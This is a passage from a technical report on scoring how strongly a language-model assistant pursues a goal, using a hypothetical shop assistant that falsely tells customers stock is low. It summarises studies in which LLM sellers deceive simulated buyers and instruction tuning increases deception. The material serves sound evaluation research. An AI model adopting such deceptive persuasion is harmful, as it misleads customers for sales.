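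Including something the assistant can't see also causes errors. In the formal model behind the house study, the seller's state includes the buyer's beliefs, which works because the buyer updates them by a known rule. A real shop assistant can't see a customer's beliefs. If a forecast assumed it could, the predicted behavior would be to drop the scarcity claim once the customer was privately convinced, and repeating the claim would look like a mistake.

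### Choosing a target

Carroll and colleagues use a causal diagram of a recommender system in which each post changes the user's state, and the user's state affects the rewards the system gets later. A similar diagram for a shop would put the customer's state between the assistant's replies and the sale. They warn that such a state is hard to divide into separate variables, because the boundary between beliefs and preferences is unclear. A customer who now says she "needs" the coat may believe something new about the stock, or may just want the coat more.

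A purchase is the easiest target to measure because the shop records it anyway. Ratings come only from customers who choose to leave one, so an assistant that pleases those customers and annoys the rest can seem to be doing well. Continued use takes weeks to observe. As Carroll and colleagues point out, a recommender can't get anyone addicted in a single step, so the series of decisions for this target has to span many conversations. Beliefs are recorded only if someone asks about them.

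The target should leave out the assistant's own text, but MacDermott and colleagues say it should sometimes include the instruction the system received. Suppose an assistant pushes sales when instructed to increase sales, and talks customers out of doubtful purchases when instructed to reduce returns. If we pool the two sets of conversations, the assistant seems to have no consistent attitude to sales. But a utility function that depends on the instruction and the purchase together predicts its behaviour in both sets.

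### Measuring a listener's beliefs

The house study shows what it takes to make a belief measurable. One language model plays the seller and another plays the buyer, who has to decide whether to come to a viewing. The five features are whether the house is big, has a garage, is in a quiet area, has a basement and has a backyard. With yes-or-no beliefs, the buyer's distance from the truth is the number of features they have wrong. *Belief misalignment* is the change in this distance over the conversation, divided by the number of replies the seller gave:

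misalignment = (distance at the end − distance at the start) / number of replies

In one sample conversation, an honest seller reduces the buyer's wrong beliefs from two to zero in three steps, for a score of −0.67. An older measure, deceptive regret, adds up all changes in belief whether or not they bring the buyer closer to the truth, so it gives the same seller a high score.

In the formal model, the buyer trusts each statement with a fixed high probability. If that probability is 90% and the buyer starts out undecided about the garage, hearing that there is one raises their belief to 90%. In the experiments, however, the researchers had a language model estimate the buyer's belief after each reply, so the recorded values are one model's estimates of another's beliefs.

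The researchers ran this with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to Llama 3.1 70B, on four tasks: the house viewing, nutrition advice, a charity appeal and a bargaining game. Twenty people rated 60 of the dialogues for deceptiveness. Their ratings correlated at 0.79 with belief misalignment, 0.74 with deceptive regret and 0.61 with a count of false statements. Without any instruction to deceive, the models had an average misalignment of 0.41, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

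The house task's average of 0.42 is easy to misread. Before rescaling, scores in that task generally ran from −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling was linear, a buyer whose beliefs got neither better nor worse would score 0.67, so an average of 0.42 would mean that buyers usually ended up *better* informed. Linear rescaling wouldn't affect MEG, but dividing by the number of replies does. That number varies between conversations, so a seller could raise its utility by misleading the buyer quickly and then stopping. It would be better to leave out the division. The total utility is then the sum of the changes after each reply, which gives soft value iteration a utility at every step.

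Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, had opposite effects in two tasks. In the house task, misalignment rose from 0.20 for the raw Llama 3.1 70B to 0.67 for the tuned version. In the nutrition task, tuning lowered it from 0.44 to 0.13 for the 8B model. The researchers conclude that models seem able to use deception as a goal-directed strategy when it is advantageous. These averages are only weak evidence for that, because they don't show whether the sellers chose their lies to suit the buyer. Since the buyers' preferences covered all 32 combinations of the five features, one could test this by checking whether sellers invent a garage mainly for buyers who want one.

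The researchers also trained a Llama 3.1 8B model to keep misalignment low. Its misalignment score was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary tuned version, a 77.6% reduction. However, its task success fell from 0.53 to 0.40. So a policy can control the measured belief, which is necessary for the belief to serve as a target.

Some other results suggest the measurements are noisy. In the house task, the tuned 70B model scored 0.68 with no special instruction, 0.47 when told to lie and 0.75 when told to be honest. The researchers suggest that the model may overcorrect when told to be honest. The buyer may also have distrusted crude lies, or the judging model may have guessed the buyer's beliefs wrongly. The researchers acknowledge that the measure overstates deception when a listener reads too much into small cues and understates it when a listener is stubborn, though they consider their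 own listener rational.

The measure also captures only beliefs about the listed features. A seller might truthfully say that a house has many bathrooms and lead the buyer to assume wrongly that it has many bedrooms. If bedrooms aren't on the list, the measure doesn't include this false belief.

### Why transcripts are not enough

The score depends on both the replies the assistant sent and what other replies would have achieved. If an assistant makes the low-stock claim to every hesitant customer, its transcripts don't show how often those customers would have bought after a different reply.

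Transcripts are more useful if the assistant varies its replies, but rare replies leave little data. If 1% of 10,000 conversations contain a plain description, and a fifth of those customers buy, the estimated purchase rate has a standard error of four percentage points. Those 100 customers may also be unusual, because the assistant may have given plain descriptions to people who already seemed keen. In principle, comparing only conversations with identical histories would remove this bias, since the assistant bases its reply only on the history. But identical histories are rare, and grouping similar ones can reintroduce the bias.

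Running other policies, as MEG requires, avoids the problem. To do this for a chatbot, researchers need a *user model*, which can be real people, simulated people or a statistical model of how people respond.

Some errors in a user model don't change the score. For example, the score stays the same if the model halves the effect of every reply in a single decision. Errors that affect some replies more than others do change it. If the model reverses the effects, so that the most persuasive reply seems the least persuasive, an assistant that seeks sales will seem to avoid them.

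### Live users

The most direct evidence comes from real people. Moore and colleagues had GPT-5 argue with paid volunteers over four turns about claims like "Social media are making people stupid", and asked them after each message to rate their agreement from 0 to 100. The volunteers fell into two groups. One group of 44 ended an average of only 4 points closer to the model's side. The other 40 moved by an average of 44 points, mostly early on, and then moved part of the way back.

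A user model that gives every customer the average response would not describe either group accurately. If an assistant can tell from customers' messages which of them respond to scarcity claims, it might make such claims only to those customers. Under the averaged model, its restraint with the others would look like indifference to sales, and its goal-directedness score would be too low.

Moore and colleagues warn that repeated questions can change how people behave, and may encourage them to give stable answers. This does little harm to the score if it dampens all changes equally, but it may not. Testing other policies on real customers also means deliberately telling some of them falsehoods. Carroll and colleagues say that outside researchers rarely get permission to test deployed systems, since the results could embarrass the owner.

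### Simulated users

A language model playing the customer can answer thousands of times without deceiving anyone, but it may not respond as a person would. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, tested this with 391 people in the UK. Each participant gave an opinion on three topics, such as universal basic income, read three Reddit comments on each, and gave their opinion again. Six language models then simulated each participant, using that person's demographics, personality and initial opinion.

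Five of the six models showed no significant overall bias in the final opinions, although their average errors ranged from 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. They changed their opinions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. When the models also had to guess the initial opinions, all six went wrong. Pohl and colleagues warn that errors may build up in longer simulations, because each round starts from the opinions the previous one produced.

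The simulated rankings of which comments people found convincing were almost unrelated to the real rankings, with a rank correlation between −0.04 and 0.02. This is the worst result for MEG because MEG depends on which replies work better than others. A simulator can get the average change in belief right and still be useless for calculating the score.

Simulated users are also persuaded by different things than real people are. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares language models with people in an online forum who had stated whether a reply changed their view. The models responded too little to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility, and they favoured surface formatting. A simulator like this may understate the effect of false scarcity, which works partly through the fear of missing out. It could also give too high a score to an assistant that formats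 its replies neatly out of habit, because the assistant would seem to be choosing what persuades, even though real customers might not care about the formatting.

Moore and colleagues tested six persuaders on simulated users, including one that only repeated that a claim was true or false. When an ordinary language model played the user, this persuader changed the model's beliefs more than GPT-5's arguments did, and it ranked second of the six. It ranked last with a more structured simulated user, which kept track of several related beliefs and adjusted them according to the arguments in each message. A language model judged the structured user about as humanlike as real participants. But when the researchers compared the simulators' final beliefs with those of real people who had started from similar beliefs, the average errors were almost the same, at 0.143 and 0.145, so it is unclear how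 much more accurate the structured user is.

Some evidence supports using simulated users. *SimulatorArena* (2025) tests whether they can replace people in evaluating assistants, and *MirrorBench* reports that its simulators ranked assistants much as people did in mathematics tutoring and document writing. But ranking whole assistants is easier than predicting the effect of single replies, and the result may not hold for shops. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real ones from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks. The simulations underestimated how well assistants performed on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. They represented speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English least accurately, so a score based on them could be wrong by different amounts for different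 customers.

### Fitted response models

A fitted response model is a formula that predicts an outcome from the type of reply and a few facts about the conversation. Researchers estimate it from data on real people, preferably from an experiment that assigned replies at random. Moore and colleagues fitted a simple one to 32 of their conversations and found that people were persuaded less when the persuader appealed more to authority. The effect was barely significant, but a similar analysis of 750 earlier debates found an effect in the same direction. If language models do overrate credibility, a simulated user might respond well to appeals to authority that make real people harder to persuade.

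Such a model takes little compute to run and is easy to inspect, but it can only represent effects that its formula allows for. If the formula gives each type of reply one fixed effect, it can't represent scarcity claims working on hesitant customers but annoying those who have complained. An assistant that makes the claim only to hesitant customers would then get too low a score. The effects of replies that are absent from the data also have to be extrapolated from the formula. Moore and colleagues' regression is correlational, so it may not predict what would happen if an assistant changed its style.

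### Beliefs, purchases and intermediate goals

A simplified version of the shop makes these choices concrete. A customer hesitates over a coat, and the assistant sends one reply. It can give facts about the coat, compare it with another coat, or falsely claim that only two are left. The customer then either believes that stock is low or doesn't, and either buys the coat or doesn't. A customer who believes that stock is low buys with probability 0.65, and one who doesn't buys with probability 0.15. With invented numbers for the effect of each reply, the user model is:

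| Reply | Probability that the customer believes stock is low | Probability of a purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Comparison | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| False scarcity | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Given these beliefs, the purchase rate is 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.6 after false scarcity and 0.1 × 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.2 after either of the other replies.

Either the belief or the purchase could be the target, and the theorem that MacDermott and colleagues prove about intermediate variables relates the two scores. Let D be the decision, S the intermediate variable and T the outcome. If D tells us nothing more about T once we know S, then

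MEG_T(D) ≤ MEG_S(D)

Here each score is the highest over all utility functions of that target. S is called a *pseudo-terminal goal* because the system behaves as though it valued S for its own sake.

The proof turns any utility function for T into an equivalent one for S by giving each value of S the expected utility that follows from it. If a purchase has utility 1 and no purchase has utility 0, then the belief that stock is low has utility 0.65 and its absence has utility 0.15. Every policy has the same expected utility under both functions, so the soft-optimal policies are also the same. Any forecast made by assuming that the assistant wants purchases can therefore also be made by assuming that it wants the belief. The best utility function for the belief predicts at least as well as the best one for purchases, and may predict better.

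In the example, the two scores are always equal. The belief and the purchase each have two possible values, so each allows only the three hypotheses that applied to the mouse's cheese, and the forecasts match. The score alone therefore can't show whether the belief is a means to the sale or a side effect.

The score for the belief can be higher than the score for the outcome if several beliefs lead to that outcome. Suppose the assistant can only give facts, claim that stock is low, or falsely claim that the price goes up tonight. Suppose also that customers believe whatever it claims, and that both claims raise sales equally. An assistant that always claims stock is low scores only 0.41 nats for seeking purchases, because an assistant with that goal would be equally likely to make either claim. It scores 1.10 nats for seeking the belief that stock is low.

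The theorem also makes distant outcomes easier to study. MacDermott and colleagues note that an agent directed at something next week must also be directed at something tomorrow. To test whether a chatbot seeks continued use, researchers could examine the user's state at the end of each conversation instead of waiting for months. But they would have to capture everything about the user through which the conversation affects later use, and a single question about beliefs is unlikely to do that.

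The condition can fail in the shop too. A comparison might convince the customer that the coat is unusually warm, which would raise sales without changing any belief about stock. The assistant could then score higher for purchases than for the belief. The condition can fail even if the reply affects sales only through the belief. Eager customers may be quicker both to believe the scarcity claim and to buy. In that case, someone who believes that stock is low without having heard the claim is more likely to be eager than someone who believes it because of the claim. The reply then still helps predict the purchase once we know the belief, so the theorem applies only if S also includes the customer's eagerness.

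## Computing the score for a language model: baseline, sampling and overfitting

In the simplified shop, the assistant answers a hesitant customer with facts, a comparison with another coat, or a false claim that only two are left. The customer then buys with probability 0.2, 0.2 or 0.6, respectively. Computing a score also requires the probability that the assistant gives each reply, and a baseline forecast to compare with the forecast based on the goal. MEG uses uniform chance as its baseline. This is reasonable in a grid world, where a random agent at least moves around the grid, but it causes problems for language.

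### Why uniform chance is a poor baseline

A policy that picks every token uniformly at random writes gibberish. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it picks the token that ends the reply only once in 100,000 steps on average, so its replies average about 100,000 tokens. An assistant that followed this policy would sell no coats. Any assistant that writes readable English will therefore sell more coats than this policy, and under MEG this counts as evidence that it seeks sales.

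The effect is large. Suppose all replies are 100 tokens long, and readable text leaves about 3 nats of uncertainty per token, compared with 11.5 for a uniform choice of tokens. Only a fraction e^−850 of all possible replies are then readable. Suppose also that readable replies divide evenly among the three types and that gibberish never leads to a sale. An assistant that makes the false scarcity claim half the time then scores about 570 nats for seeking sales, and one that makes it a tenth of the time scores about 340. Even an assistant that talked customers out of buying, so that only 5% of them bought, would score about 70 nats for seeking sales. The same problem affects any goal that requires the customer to understand the reply.

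Researchers face a related choice when they train an agent with a penalty for departing from a default policy. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) calls the case for a uniform default "less obvious" when there are very many possible actions, and generating language involves more possible actions than almost any other task.

Sorting replies into types removes the gibberish, but there is still no reason to expect each type equally often. Suppose ordinary speech in a shop is 45% facts, 45% comparisons and 10% false scarcity, while the assistant's replies are 25% facts, 25% comparisons and 50% false scarcity. Against a uniform baseline, the assistant scores only 0.059 nats for seeking sales, because 50% is not far above a third. Ordinary speech scores 0.150 nats for *avoiding* sales, because 10% is well below a third. The score therefore makes the ordinary speaker look more goal-directed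 than the assistant, and it barely reflects the fivefold increase in false scarcity claims.

### Tilting a reference policy

One solution is to replace uniform chance with a *reference policy*, a model of ordinary speech. This could be a base model, which is a language model before it is trained to be an assistant. The *reference-relative score* is MEG calculated against the reference policy instead of uniform chance. The score is this report's own adaptation, since MacDermott and colleagues define MEG only against uniform chance, but researchers have used its components for years.

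The forecast starts from the reference policy's probabilities and tilts them towards replies that serve the goal:

π_β(d | h) = π_ref(d | h) · exp(β · Q(h, d)) / Z_β(h)

Here h is the conversation so far, d is the assistant's next reply, and Q(h, d) is the expected utility of giving that reply. Dividing by Z_β(h), the sum of the numerators over all replies, makes the probabilities add up to one. At β = 0 the forecast is the reference policy. A positive β makes replies with high utility more likely than they are under the reference policy, and a negative β makes them less likely.

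MEG's forecast is justified as the most random policy with a given average utility, and the tilted forecast has a similar justification. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026), which studies a different kind of generative model, proves that tilting reaches a required average reward with the smallest possible departure from the original distribution. Under the tilted forecast, the assistant therefore talks like the reference policy except where the goal favors saying something else.

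If the reference policy is uniform, the policy that departs least from it is also the most random one, so the measure reduces to MEG. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same relationship to treat maximum-entropy training as a special case of training with a reference policy. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes an inverse reinforcement learning method, introduced by Boularias and co-authors in 2011, that keeps the learner's behaviour close to that of a baseline policy. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2020) shows that the older maximum-entropy method is equivalent to this one with a uniform baseline, provided that all the recorded action sequences have the same length. Both inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a goal, but they don't score how strongly a system pursues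 it.

The score for a single decision is

score = max over β of E_π[ ln π_β(D | h) − ln π_ref(D | h) ]

where E_π again averages over the assistant's actual behaviour. Substituting the tilted forecast gives a simpler form:

score = max over β of ( β · E_π[Q] − E[ ln Z_β(h) ] )

For the sales assistant, with a purchase worth 1 and no purchase worth 0, the best β is 5.49. At that value, exp(βQ) is 3 for facts and comparisons and 27 for false scarcity. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives weights of 1.35, 1.35 and 2.7, which add up to Z = 5.4. Dividing by Z gives a forecast of 25%, 25% and 50%, which matches the assistant's policy exactly. The assistant's average utility is 0.4, so its score is 5.49 × 0.4 − ln 5.4 = 0.511 nats, almost nine times its score against uniform chance.

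With a reference policy, splitting a reply type into subtypes that all have the same effect on sales no longer raises the score. The subtypes share the original type's probability, so Z stays the same.

For several decisions in a row, one can still use soft value iteration, with the reference policy as a weight in the softened maximum:

V(h) = (1/β) · ln Σ π_ref(d | h) · exp(β · Q(h, d))

Working backwards through the conversation one decision at a time averages over the customer's possible responses before applying the exponential weighting. The shortcut of sampling whole conversations from the reference policy and weighting each by the exponential of its total utility also gives extra weight to conversations in which the customer happened to be generous, as if the assistant could choose the customer's replies.

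### How much of the change a goal explains

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* KL(p‖q) is the average number of nats a forecaster loses by using the distribution q when the true distribution is p. It is zero if the two are the same and positive otherwise. The assistant's divergence from the reference policy, KL(π‖π_ref), measures how much its speech differs from ordinary speech for any reason.

This divergence limits the score, because for any β

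E_π[ ln π_β − ln π_ref ] = KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π‖π_β)

and the last term can't be negative. As with MEG, the score can't be negative either, so it lies between zero and the assistant's divergence from the reference policy.

At the best finite β, the forecast has the same average utility as the assistant. An identity in the proof in *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* then divides the total exactly:

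KL(π‖π_ref) = KL(π_β‖π_ref) + KL(π‖π_β)

The first term on the right is the score, and the second is what the goal does not explain. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves that the first term never falls as β rises from zero, so a stronger pull towards the goal never reduces the departure from ordinary speech. Dividing the score by KL(π‖π_ref) gives the share of the assistant's departure that the goal explains.

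For the assistant above, the share is 100%. If it instead gave facts 40% of the time, comparisons 10% and false scarcity 50%, the divergence would rise to 0.607 nats while the score stayed at 0.511, so the share would be 84%. The remaining 0.096 nats would come from its preference for facts over comparisons, which a desire for sales can't explain because both sell equally well.

Economists judge theories with a similar ratio, called *completeness*, which Fudenberg and co-authors proposed. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) defines it as

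completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − smallest possible error)

and gives the example of a model with a completeness of 0.25, which removes a quarter of the error that any model could remove. If error means minus the average log-probability and the reference policy is the baseline, completeness is the share that the goal explains.

A share of 100% means little in a single situation where only one of three replies stands out, because some β will always match how often the assistant gives that reply. The share becomes informative when one β has to fit several situations. Suppose half of the conversations reach the assistant while the customer is hesitating and half after the customer has paid, when no reply can affect the sale. The reference policy makes the false claim 10% of the time in both situations. Two assistants make it half the time to hesitant customers,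 but only one returns to 10% after payment.

| Assistant's behaviour after payment | Divergence from the reference (nats per reply) | Score for seeking sales | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to ordinary speech | 0.255 | 0.255 | 100% |
| Keeps making the claim half the time | 0.511 | 0.255 | 50% |

Both assistants have the same score because they treat hesitant customers alike. The goal explains a smaller share of the departure from the baseline for the assistant that makes pointless claims to people who have already paid. Researchers should report both the score and the share, since a goal could explain 100% of a departure too small to matter.

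### Choosing a reference policy

The score depends heavily on how often the reference policy makes false scarcity claims. In every row of this table, the assistant makes them 50% of the time and the other two replies are equally common. Negative numbers mean that the assistant avoids sales relative to the reference policy.

| False scarcity in the reference policy | Assistant's score for seeking sales (nats) |
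|---|---|
| 1% | 1.61 |
| 10% | 0.51 |
| 33% (the same as uniform chance) | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 70% | −0.09 |

In the fourth row, the assistant deceives half of its hesitant customers and scores zero, because the score measures only what the assistant has added to its reference policy. If a base model was trained on so much advertising that it makes false scarcity claims half the time in a shop, an assistant that inherits the habit behaves no differently from that model. Human advertisers may well have written those claims to increase sales, so a zero doesn't show that the habit is unrelated to selling.

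To test whether a company's training made its assistant pushier, the natural reference policy is the same model before that training. Testing whether the assistant is pushier than honest shop staff would require a reference built from how honest staff talk. The two questions can have different answers, so a report should always name the reference policy used for each score. Also reporting the score against a uniform distribution over reply types would at least reveal some habits that the assistant shares with its reference.

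### Some goal fits any behaviour

So far the goal has been a purchase, chosen in advance. Researchers who are free to search for a goal will always find one. MacDermott and colleagues warn that it "would not be very insightful" to compute a language model's goal-directedness with respect to its own text, because a flexible enough utility function could reward whatever the model writes.

A common training method makes this easy to see. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, wanted to train language models on people's choices between pairs of replies without first building a separate model of the reward. They used the fact that the tilting formula also works in reverse. Given a reference policy and any other policy that gives some probability to the same replies, one can solve for the reward that turns one into the other. Up to a constant that is the same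 for every reply to a given prompt, this reward is

r(h, d) = ln π(d | h) − ln π_ref(d | h)

Substituting this reward into the tilting formula with β = 1 cancels the reference policy and leaves only π. So π is exactly the policy that maximizes this reward minus a penalty for departing from the reference.

For the sales assistant, the reward is −0.59 for facts, −0.59 for comparisons and 1.61 for false scarcity. This reward explains 100% of the assistant's departure from ordinary speech. A reward constructed the same way would explain 100% for any other assistant, even the one that keeps making the claim after payment, for which the desire for sales explains only half. But such a reward only restates, as a utility function, which replies the assistant gives more or less often than the reference policy does, so it predicts nothing beyond what counting the replies would show.

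The same is true if each token is a decision. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) prove in *From r to Q* that a language model is always optimal, in the soft sense, for some reward on tokens, although this reward "may not be smooth or well-behaved". *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) applies the idea to two models from different companies, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. It treats the difference in their log-probabilities as the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. This is useful for comparing which words the two models favour, but it would be strange to conclude that Llama is pursuing a goal that Gemma lacks.

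*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) shows a similar connection in the other direction. One method of fitting rewards to text becomes ordinary next-token training when its regularisation is set to zero. So fitting a goal to text without some restriction amounts to fitting another language model.

### Guarding against an overfitted goal

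The most important restriction is to choose a target outside the assistant's text. The usual model of text generation doesn't supply one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a model in which the state is the text so far, each action adds a token, and no reward is given. A target such as a purchase or a customer's belief has to come from a user model. A goal defined by such a target can't distinguish between replies that have the same effect on the customer, such as facts and comparisons in the shop.

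An outside target can still be too detailed. If the target is the customer's entire next message, customers will often repeat what they have just read ("Only two left? I'll take one"), and a utility function that rewards this echo is rewarding the assistant's own words. Even with a short list of outcomes, the utility function can be too flexible if there are few situations. Suppose that the customer can buy, ask a question or leave. If the three replies lead to sufficiently different mixtures of these outcomes, we can choose a utility function that gives the replies any three values, and so can fit any policy that sometimes uses all three. Using the same utility function across 40 situations makes this much harder, because the policy then has 80 free probabilities, while the utility function and β together have only two adjustable numbers.

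Researchers can therefore limit themselves to a few utility functions that they write down in advance, such as a purchase, a belief about stock and a good rating. They could also penalise complicated utility functions, as MacDermott and colleagues mention. To check whether a class of utility functions is restrictive enough, researchers can fit it to made-up behaviour. Economists do this too. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes *restrictiveness*, a measure of how well a model can approximate synthetic data, as a companion to completeness. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) argues that a good model should rule out regularities that people could conceivably show but don't. If a class of goals explains 90% of the departure for randomly generated assistants, then explaining 90% for a real one means very little.

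Testing on new conversations catches overfitting. As a rule of thumb, each adjustable number in a hypothesis adds about half a nat to its total score on the data used to fit it, even if the number captures nothing real. Fifty such numbers fitted to 500 replies would add about 0.05 nats per reply, nearly as much as the assistant's whole score against uniform chance. On new data, this gain becomes a loss of roughly the same size.

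The new conversations should also cover new situations. Researchers might fit β to conversations about coats, where the assistant makes the false claim half the time, and test it on conversations about shoes. If shoe customers respond the same way but the assistant follows the reference policy, the forecast does 0.37 nats per reply worse than the reference. A score on new data can be negative because the researchers cannot choose β after seeing the replies.

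*Shuffled controls* test whether the goal matters or whether any set of numbers would score as well. One version randomly reassigns the purchase rates among the reply types and computes the score again. If we swap the rates for facts and false scarcity, the assistant's score falls from 0.511 to 0.086 nats, and the best β becomes negative. But a single situation has only three distinct assignments of the rates, so the true one would score highest by chance a third of the time. With 20 situations, there are about 3.5 billion assignments.

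Another version keeps the purchase rates but shuffles the assistant's replies between conversations, which preserves how often it uses each reply but breaks any connection with the customer's situation. The score of the assistant that returns to ordinary speech after payment falls from 0.255 to 0.077 nats, because the shuffled replies include scarcity claims to people who have paid. The score of the assistant that makes the claim equally often in every conversation stays at 0.255 nats, because it came entirely from how often the assistant makes the claim. A fixed habit would explain that frequency just as well.

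None of these checks can detect a user model that makes the same error in every conversation, such as overrating neat formatting.

### From sampled replies to a score

The procedure below is a proposal that combines MEG with the reference policy and the checks above. It treats one reply in each conversation as the decision.

1. Write down the reply types, the target, the utility function and the reference policy before looking at any outcomes.
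2. Collect a set of openings, which are conversations that stop just before the assistant's next reply. Include customers who hesitate, complain or have already paid.
3. Sample many replies to each opening from the assistant and from the reference policy. Sort them into types without telling the coders which policy wrote which reply.
4. For each type of reply to each opening, take several differently worded examples and let the user model respond. Continue each conversation to its end and record what happens.
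5. Average the outcomes to estimate Q for each type of reply to each opening.
6. On some of the openings, find the β at which the forecast has the same average Q as the assistant's replies.
7. On the remaining openings, compare the forecast's log-probabilities with those of the reference policy. Report the score, the assistant's divergence from the reference and the results of the shuffled controls.

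In the fourth step, the obvious choice is to let the assistant itself continue the simulated conversation, so that Q includes the effect of what it usually says later. If another model took over and always offered a discount at the end, the first reply would seem to matter less than it does.

Some types of reply may never occur after some openings. For example, the assistant might never tell a customer who has complained that stock is low, but the calculation still requires an estimate of what would happen if it did. Researchers would have to write such replies themselves or instruct a model to write them. These replies may be more or less persuasive than what the assistant would have written, so researchers should record their source.

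Reply types also make Z easier to compute. With three types, Z is a sum of three terms, whereas Rafailov and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper that it takes a lot of computation to estimate when a reply can be any text. One can estimate Z without types by averaging exp(βQ) over replies sampled from the reference policy. This avoids sorting the replies and takes account of differences within a type. But each sampled reply needs its own estimate of Q, and one simulation per reply is far too few. If each reply's value is whether one simulated customer bought, the calculation compares sales rates of 40% for the assistant and 24% for the reference. It then gives 0.06 nats instead of 0.51, because the randomness in customers' decisions hides most of the difference between the replies.

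### Counting the simulated conversations

Suppose that a study uses 40 openings and samples 100 replies to each from both the assistant and the reference policy. That is 8,000 replies to sort. To estimate Q, it takes 10 differently worded replies of each of the three types for every opening and simulates 10 continuations of each:

40 openings × 3 types × 10 wordings × 10 continuations = 12,000 simulated conversations

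Running the simulations with three user models, to see whether the result depends on the simulator, takes 36,000 continuations. If each continuation has four further messages from each side, the models write 288,000 messages. Fitting β and running the shuffled controls require no further simulations, and neither does testing another target, as long as the researchers recorded it the first time. Estimating a separate value for every sampled reply from 100 continuations each would take 800,000 in total for a single user model.

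With real customers in place of simulated ones, the 12,000 conversations would include 4,000 in which the shop deliberately lied about its stock.

One hundred continuations of each type of reply are enough when the replies have very different effects. A purchase rate of 20% then has a standard error of about 4 percentage points if the conversations are independent, so it is easy to distinguish from a rate of 60%. But if two replies differ by only 5 points, the standard error of the difference is almost 6 points, and the study may well get their order wrong. Reducing that error to 1 point takes 3,200 continuations of each type, or 384,000 conversations with one user model. Random errors in Q usually make a goal's predictions less accurate, so a low score may only reflect too few simulations.

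The count grows much faster if several replies in a row are decisions. With three types of reply and 30 simulated responses to each, every turn multiplies the number of branches by 90, so four turns from a single opening give about 66 million. Researchers would have to replace most of this tree with a learned estimate of how valuable each conversation is likely to be, and errors in that estimate would affect the score.

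### Why log-probabilities mislead after reasoning

A language model computes a probability for every token, but the probability of a false scarcity claim is a sum over every possible way of wording it. It is therefore estimated by sampling 100 replies and counting those that make the claim. This applies even to a model that answers immediately, and models that write out their reasoning first pose a more serious problem.

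In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, find its way through grid mazes. Once the model has finished reasoning about a move, the probability of that move's token is close to 1, so it is a poor measure of how uncertain the model was. They therefore ran the model 10 times on each grid, with some randomness in the sampling, and counted how often it chose each action.

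The sales assistant would behave in the same way. Suppose that half of its reasoning traces end with a plan to mention low stock, after which it makes the claim 99% of the time. The other half end with a different plan, after which it makes the claim 1% of the time. Its overall rate is 50%, as before:

P(reply | h) = Σ P(trace | h) · P(reply | h, trace)

Researchers who read the probabilities after only one trace would calculate a score of 2.22 nats for seeking sales if the trace is of the first kind, and 0.07 nats for *avoiding* them if it is of the second. The correct score is 0.511 nats. The assistant's randomness is mostly in which trace it writes, so researchers have to generate a new trace for every sample. They also need to use the same sampling settings as the shop, because a lower temperature makes likely tokens more likely and so changes the policy.

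Rates estimated by counting samples are noisy. With 10 samples, an estimate of 50% has a standard error of 16 percentage points. With 100 samples from the reference policy, a true rate of 10% can easily come out as 7% or 13%, and the assistant's score for that opening then becomes 0.67 or 0.40 nats, respectively.

Rare replies cause the most difficulty. The assistant scores 1.61 nats if the reference policy makes the false claim once in 100 replies, and 2.76 nats if it does so once in 1,000. Researchers can hardly distinguish these two rates from a sample of 100 replies. If the claim never appears in the sample, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%, so researchers could report only that the score is probably above 1.08 nats.

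## What goal measurements on language models have found

There seems to be no published MEG score for a language model in conversation, but several studies have measured related things: how well a few goals predict a speaker's choice of remark, which reward would explain the effects of training, how much of its ability a model uses, and whether its mistakes follow from mistaken beliefs. Much stronger systems have since replaced the models in these studies, so the methods will probably stay useful longer than the rankings.

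### Choosing between honest and kind remarks

*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to MEG for conversation. It takes a formula that Yoon and co-authors published in 2020 to explain polite speech in people and fits it to language models. In each test, someone asks what the speaker thought of, for example, a cake they baked. The speaker's true opinion is between one and five stars, and the speaker picks one of eight remarks: four descriptive words and their negations, such as "not amazing".

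The formula gives the probability of remark u when the true opinion is s:

P(u | s) ∝ exp( α · [ ω_inf · U_inf + ω_soc · U_soc + ω_pre · U_pre ] )

This is a soft-optimal policy with a weighted mixture of three utilities, and α is its rationality parameter. All three utilities depend on what a listener would conclude from the remark:

- U_inf, the informational utility, is the logarithm of the probability that the listener then gives to the speaker's true opinion.
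- U_soc, the social utility, is the number of stars that the listener then expects.
- U_pre, the presentational utility, is the logarithm of the probability that the listener gives to the speaker having a certain balance φ between honesty and kindness. A φ of 1 means that the speaker wants to seem purely informative, and 0 purely kind.

The listener is a mathematical model. To build it, the researchers first asked the language model which remarks are literally true of which star ratings. From the answers they derived a listener who takes every remark literally, then a speaker who chooses remarks for that listener, and finally a second listener who infers why such a speaker would choose a given remark. The formula describes a speaker addressing this second listener.

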